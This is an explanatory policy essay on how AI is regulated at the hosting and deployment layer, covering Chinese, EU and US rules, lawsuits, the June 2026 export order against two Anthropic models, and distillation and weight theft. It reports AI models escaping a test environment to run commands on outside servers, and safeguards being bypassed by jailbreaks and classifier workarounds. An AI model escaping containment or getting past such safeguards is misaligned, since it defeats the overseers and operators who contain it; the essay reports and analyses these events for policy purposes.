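The register still seems to miss many AI products. By July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the register three months later, though some of the 14,000 may have filed properly and broken other rules.

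### What the Chinese assessment tests

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, explains how to assess a service. It lists 31 risks, according to a 2026 translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the rest are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and violations of personal rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter for services in sensitive fields like medicine.

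The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each political and discrimination risk and 20 or more for each of the others, and updates them every month. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so that a chatbot cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

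A 90 per cent pass mark may suit a regulator who cares about the general run of what millions of people read. It is far too low for a danger that needs only one bad answer. If a model failed one time in ten, and each failure were independent of the others, someone who tried ten risky prompts would get at least one harmful answer with probability:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The list also omits help with biological weapons and models that escape their operator's control. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that China's record shows a review before launch "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". The filing totals support them, but testing what a chatbot says about politics takes much less work than testing whether a model could help someone start a pandemic. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of how much testing for pandemic risk would slow a laboratory.

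Some of the standard's duties apply to training. A company may not train on any source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", and it must keep records of where its data came from. A host running someone else's open weights could test the model's answers but would struggle to meet these requirements without the developer's help.

After launch, a provider in China must stop illegal output, retrain the model where necessary and report to the authorities. It must also monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter banned content. This monitoring could catch someone asking for help with a weapon, but it also catches people who want to discuss forbidden political subjects, so a democracy could not simply copy the Chinese system.

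The standard also covers models that run on a customer's own phone. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the phone must have a keyword filter, keep safety logs and receive updates whenever it is online. Three such services completed filing in September and October 2026. These duties apply after the weights have left the company's computers, but they depend on a manufacturer that controls the phone's software, and no manufacturer has that control when someone downloads K3 to a private server.

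### Transparency and deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separates the "provider" of an AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market, from the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. A bank that answers customers with a chatbot built by another company is a deployer. The deployer category is narrower than the deployment layer, which also includes the company that runs the model.

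Under Article 50 of the Act, which Graylin and Rosenwasser say takes effect in August 2026, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. They must also mark generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and they must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act does not count private use as deployment, so a person who makes a fake image of a neighbour at home has no duties under it.

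The marking duty covers open-source systems too, but a user can often remove the mark. The original release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, added an invisible watermark that anyone could turn off by deleting a line of code. A hosted service can apply the mark on its own computers, where the user cannot turn it off.

Deployers have heavier duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring.

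The EU is also extending product liability to software, including AI, through a directive that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, so it would usually not cover a volunteer who publishes a model but would cover a company selling access to the same model.

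### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation. The operator must say the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes a referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

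The duties to children depend on whether the operator knows a user is a child, which gives companies some reason not to ask users' ages. A stricter rule would require age checks, which make every adult prove their age too. New York has had a companion chatbot law since November 2025. China's rules for human-like services, which took effect in July 2026, forbid operators from passing users' conversations to third parties, according to gmt8press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026).

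All these laws place duties on an operator. When a teenager runs an open-weight model as a companion on a home computer, there is no operator, so nobody has a duty to notice a crisis. Few teenagers do this, so the laws would still protect most of the children they were written for.

### The suits against OpenAI

American states have also turned to general consumer law. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Florida had already opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's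 Office, 2026). Prosecutors could read those conversations because OpenAI ran the model and kept the record. If the gunman had used a private copy of an open model, the only logs would have been on his own machine.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits contain long identical passages because the states share lawyers. Newsroom America's brief *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reports that Texas has also sued, which would bring the total to at least ten states.

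Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the October allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate that version. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

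The suits mostly ask courts to impose penalties and to order changes to ChatGPT, which OpenAI could make on its own computers. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. A consumer suit about a chatbot could therefore limit what a developer trains. Judges may hesitate to go that far, because a statute about misleading customers is a weak basis for deciding which research is safe.

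Lawsuits are slow and usually start after someone has been hurt, but they can change a whole industry if the defendant has enough to lose. Facing claims from nearly every state over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Italy and the DeepSeek app

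In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot app was near the top of the download charts, and the company had just published the weights of its R1 model under a permissive licence. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the app collected and whether the company stored it in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day later. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called that answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

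The order did not affect the weights, which stayed on Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services in the same week, so an Italian company could use the model without dealing with DeepSeek.

Whether the order failed depends on its purpose. The Garante objected to personal data going to a company in China that denied any duty to protect it. A copy of R1 on a server in Milan sends nothing to DeepSeek, so the order did not need to cover it. If the Garante had objected instead to what the model could help people do, the order would have failed, because every copy would have carried the same danger.

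Italy had blocked a hosted model before, at the end of March 2023, when the Garante stopped ChatGPT over similar concerns and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. ChatGPT returned after about four weeks with an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI wanted the Italian market and had no open-weight equivalent for Italians to use instead. DeepSeek at first showed less interest in the Italian market, though it later promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

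### Grok and the downloadable deepfake models

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

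Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026. On 9 January X limited image generation in its public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day X said that it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. That was about three weeks after the trouble started and nine days after Ofcom's first contact.

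The correction was incomplete. Reuters reporters later asked Grok for sexualised versions of photographs, often saying that the person had not consented, and it complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first batch and 29 of 43 in a second. In February, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images, according to Merits & Tree. But xAI had only one service to fix, and regulators could keep testing it and threatening fines until it improved.

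Nobody controls downloadable models the way an operator controls a hosted service. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 publicly available deepfake models, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the models they studied, 96 per cent depicted women. Most of the models are small add-on files for one person's face, and making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer.

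Many of the files were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of these models that users had moved to Hugging Face. Removing the files from both sites would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The two counts measure different things, since one download may produce no abusive images or thousands. But Grok probably produced images faster than the downloadable models, because anyone could use it by replying to a post. The hosted service did more harm in a short time and was much easier to correct.

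### Regulating uses instead of models

The Grok case supports the argument of people who want the law to regulate uses of AI rather than models. They argue that the same model can write a school play or a fraudulent email, so legislators should forbid the fraud. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of May 2025, takes this approach. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies whether the image came from Grok or from a model running on someone's laptop.

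Kristian Stout argues on economic grounds in Truth on the Market that a company providing access to a model may be the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent misuse most cheaply, because it sees accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Dries Buytaert makes a similar point about AI agents on dri.es. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions a product builder has given the model.

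Some harms are difficult to regulate because they happen before there is a lawful user or use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment through several unpatched software flaws and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. No customer had asked for anything, and OpenAI had not deployed the models for the task. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 3 August, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office said they wanted all such tests to stop until OpenAI could show it could control them. They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which fit awkwardly because nobody had bought the experimental models.

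A defender of the use-based position can reply that OpenAI was the user when it tested the model, that the intrusion caused damage, and that a company that has to pay for such damage will contain its next test better. Liability works for a break-in that a company can afford to compensate, but it works badly for an engineered pandemic, which no company could pay for, and for published weights, whose next user may be anonymous and abroad. Buytaert's exception, which lets a government block a dangerous release, only works if someone tests the model beforehand, so even his system needs some duties on developers.

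## The June 2026 order that cut off access to two hosted models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export law requiring it to deny foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. By contrast, the states suing OpenAI may wait years for a judgment. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It withdrew the controls after 18 days, before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

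### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were two forms of one model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered two forms because it wanted to sell most of the model's abilities to the public but limit its hacking skills to people it had vetted.

Fable 5 was for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for signs that someone was distilling the model. When a classifier flagged an exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests as well, so that a person who got slightly past them would probably still find nothing dangerous. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 per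 cent of sessions.

Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government for security specialists and infrastructure companies. It planned a similar programme for biologists, who would get Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards but without the biology ones. A developer can offer one model in several forms only while it keeps the weights private, because anyone who had the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

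Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours before the launch looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, and did not find one. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic warned that it probably could not prevent such techniques, but hoped to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including requests sent through other companies' clouds.

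### Eighteen days in June

Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass part of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The report reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*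 (2026), that it was switching off both models for all customers. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Under its terms, Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, without a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, although it was the version with more safeguards.

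On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shown officials what the models could do and given them the partners' names. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release and described the government reviews as unsustainable. No published letter compelled OpenAI to do this, but its main competitor had just lost two products overnight.

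The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. Mythos 5 remained available only to a set of American organisations while the company and the government discussed who else could have it.

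### What an is-informed letter does

The 12 June letter was an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department's export office, BIS, can send one without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that no such review took place in Anthropic's case.

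Commerce had sent these letters fairly often to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that public restrictions often followed. Speed and secrecy make sense when officials learn that a shipment is about to leave for a weapons laboratory, but a letter is a much blunter tool when it covers every foreigner in the world and the product has hundreds of millions of users.

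Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

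Both grounds have weaknesses. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. In the same letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the rule concerns particular countries, and Lutnick used it to restrict a Canadian lawyer as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. The firm found no precedent for this.

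### Whether using a model exports it

Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. This is called a "deemed export". For example, a chip designer in Texas who shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague at the next desk has exported it to Canada. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

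A deemed export therefore requires a controlled technology, a foreign person and a release. If the recipient is outside the country, the government must instead show that the company sent the technology abroad. Both tests depend on what Commerce regards as the technology. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and export law fits some better than others.

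| What Commerce would control | Whom the control would cover | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreigners who receive the file, and foreign employees who work with it | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Certain answers | Foreign users who get information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Arguably, if the department names the item |
| All use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, since the department has long treated remote use differently |

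Customers of a hosted service never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have affected only a limited group of Anthropic's employees. Controlling dangerous answers would have addressed the department's worry about hacking more directly. But Lutnick required a licence for access to the models as a whole, without naming any kind of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help someone build.

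BIS had previously told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them to sell software abroad. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but Lutnick did not explain the change in his letter.

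Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes two more points against the department. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that having potential access to technology is not by itself a release, because the technology has not been revealed. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

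Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can gain much of the technology through distillation, by using the model repeatedly. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions this, because sharing object code does not count as a release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. But distillation takes an enormous number of requests, so it would justify limits on suspicious accounts better than a ban that applies even to a Canadian programmer's first question.

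The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion because so many people used Fable 5. That argument seems harder to defend, because the public could buy the model's answers but could not obtain its software or weights.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to export-controlled items. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, a practice Commerce restricted by a separate rule in November. The bill was still pending in the Senate when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

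Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The bill is useful but weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

Passing the bill would also solve only part of the department's problem, because it would cover remote access only to items already subject to export control. Commerce would still have to show that a hosted model is such an item. The Diffusion Rule's entry for weights might have helped, but the administration had abandoned it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category in its control list for newly identified technologies. Other developers would at least learn from a public entry which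 abilities the government was worried about.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the letter, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers, and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

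Legion also relied on Congress's limit on the president's emergency powers over "informational materials", which would have raised the question of whether a model's answers are information. The weakness of that argument was that the letter was based on the export statute, not the emergency one. The department's own advisory opinions gave Legion a stronger argument, though courts usually give officials considerable latitude on national security.

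The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the judge never ruled. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. She was speaking for a client, but she is right about the legal position. Commerce has withdrawn the controls without giving up its claim that it can control remote access, and it could send another letter at any time.

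### Stopping a service and sorting its users

Stopping the two models was easy because only Anthropic ran them, the government knew whom to write to, and the company feared the penalties. Its customers could not keep a copy running.

Excluding only foreigners was much harder. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, so it can't distinguish a Canadian student in Ohio from an American one. A host that sells through an API may know which company pays the bill but not who works there or who uses the products it builds on the model. Legion was an American customer with a valid account, but the order covered part of its team.

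Better identity checks could reduce the problem. Anthropic could in time check documents before giving access to its most capable models, as banks do before opening accounts. But it had only hours to comply, and checking the passports of hundreds of millions of people would be costly, exclude many who had done nothing wrong, and require collecting a great deal of sensitive data.

Such a rule can work when the provider knows who its customers are. Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, so Lutnick could restore their access by attaching a list to his second letter. No such list existed for Fable 5, so the government restored Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer hacking safeguards.

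Nationality was also a poor indicator of danger. A technique that bypasses a model's safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, but the letter did not restrict Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models for weaknesses, lost access. If the safeguards had failed badly, the worldwide shutdown protected people better than the letter's terms would have.

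### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly sent the letter as a last resort after the company refused.

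Anthropic denied that the fault was serious. At the time of the letter, the government had given it only spoken evidence, but it later tested what it believed was the same material. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results, and that the reported technique allowed only routine defensive work. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

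Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which account of the fault is right.

Part of the case for the order holds regardless of who was right about the technique. Officials often have to act before the evidence is complete, and access to a hosted model can be restored. Eighteen days without Fable 5 cost Anthropic and its customers money, but a successful attack on a bank or an electricity network could cost far more. Advance notice might also have given an attacker time to use the model before access ended. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on AI, accept that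 a model with strong hacking skills and failed safeguards could give a hostile actor real advantages. The order also led to a better classifier and closer government testing, although officials might have got both by asking for them.

The case against the order is mostly about procedure. Lutnick published no standard that a model had to meet, and he gave Anthropic neither a deadline for a decision nor a hearing. The four House members asked whether other models with similar abilities had faced the same test, and who in the administration could restore access. Their questions carried some weight because two of the members, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, belonged to the president's party. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could not tell from this statement what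 they had to do.

Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the armed forces use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the Commerce letter. In August a federal judge struck down the label as unconstitutional retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A divided appeals court in Washington then sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Neither ruling concerned the export order. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the letter suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though they treated OpenAI much more gently.

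Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress has defined and that is based on technical facts. Kessler pointed instead to the president's June order on voluntary review. He told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of them, Ted Lieu, had signed the letter to Lutnick.

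### GLM-5.2 and the foreign reaction

On 13 June, the day after the letter, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use, change and sell the model. It advertised the model as open to users in any country, and companies could run it on their own hardware. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

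Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as a response to the order. The order plausibly explains the advertising, and perhaps the timing, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. Chinese models were also gaining customers long before June. On OpenRouter, their share rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so these figures probably overstate the change in the wider market.

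The releases also don't show that the order failed in its aim. Lutnick was trying to keep a particular model's hacking abilities from foreign intelligence services, and the announcements don't prove that GLM-5.2 had those abilities. The blocked models were easiest to replace for ordinary customers whom the government had no reason to stop, such as a Brazilian company that only needed help with its software and could download GLM-5.2 instead.

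Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order locked most of the American laboratories' engineers out of their best models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Their argument about customers is stronger. A foreign bank that built its systems on Fable 5 now knows that the US government can cut off its access on a Friday evening without giving a reason, but could not disable a copy of GLM-5.2 on the bank's own servers. As more foreign customers switch to models they can run themselves, future orders to American hosts will affect fewer of them.

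## How a capability escapes control at each layer

A Brazilian bank that replaced Claude Fable 5 with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in June would have got around the American order without breaking any law. There are at least five routes by which a capability can reach people a government wants to exclude, and most rules block only one or two.

| Route | What it defeats | Whether anyone can reverse it |
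|---|---|---|
| A developer outside the rule publishes comparable weights | Rules on weights, and any order to a host whose customers can switch | No |
| Someone steals the weights | Security and export rules on weights, and the host's safeguards | No |
| A competitor distils the model through the hosted service | The host's limits on who may use the model | The host can close accounts but cannot recover the answers |
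| A user gets past the safeguards of a hosted service | Rules on hosts | The host can ban the user and fix the fault, but cannot undo the harm |
| Another developer builds the same ability independently | Rules at both layers, unless they also bind that developer | Only if that developer's own government acts before the weights are public |

### Publication outside the rule's reach

American rules on releasing weights bind American developers, but most of the leading open models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Once one of these developers releases a model's weights, an American licence requirement restricts access only to what American models can do better.

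Hacking is the clearest recent case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can also build such attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

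Anthropic sells a competing product, and GLM-5.3 may not be as good a hacker as Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's study for Epoch AI, rates GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, the restriction on Mythos Preview still gave some protection in the autumn, though less than in April.

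### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights escapes all of the host's controls. The developer may not notice the theft because it keeps its own copy. Theft can also happen before release, while a company is using the model only for its own research.

There is very little public evidence of how often model weights escape control. Two well-known leaks involved people who apparently had permission to hold the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither case shows how well a laboratory can protect weights that never leave its own computers.

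An intelligence service that had stolen a frontier model would keep quiet about it, so the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. The European code of practice gives companies five days to report a theft of weights, but they can report only the thefts they detect.

### Distillation through a hosted service

Distillation lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without obtaining the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids competitors to distil its models and does not sell access to them in China.

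Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five:

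| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. A host can notice use that heavy, and Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, but the traffic soon moved to another. A company that buys recorded conversations from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, is harder to detect because the original requests came from ordinary users. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, and purchases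 of recorded conversations much less so.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, joined the accusation in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also asserts that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which the people Techdirt consulted in July had found hard to believe. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic describes traffic mostly to its Opus models and does not mention Fable 5, so outsiders have little evidence for the agencies' claim about Fable 5 beyond their word. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

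Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". In September the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

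Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic says so too, but that does not refute the charge about fake accounts. The accusers have a commercial or national interest in making the charge, and outsiders cannot check their totals. Those totals measure how much a company collected, not how much its model improved. Anthropic says its own research found large improvements from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also reports that distillation can strengthen a model in biology or hacking even when the answers hardly touch on those subjects. If so, a host cannot stop dangerous abilities from leaking just by filtering dangerous topics.

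Safeguards made some difference. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to collect hacking answers from Fable 5, gave up, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which the general public could not use. A host can apparently prevent distillation of a model by vetting every customer, but a competitor will then distil the best model still on general sale.

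### Misuse of a hosted service

A user who gets past a host's safeguards receives the model's help but not its weights. This can happen on the day of launch, but the host can then stop it, as Anthropic did with its new classifier in June.

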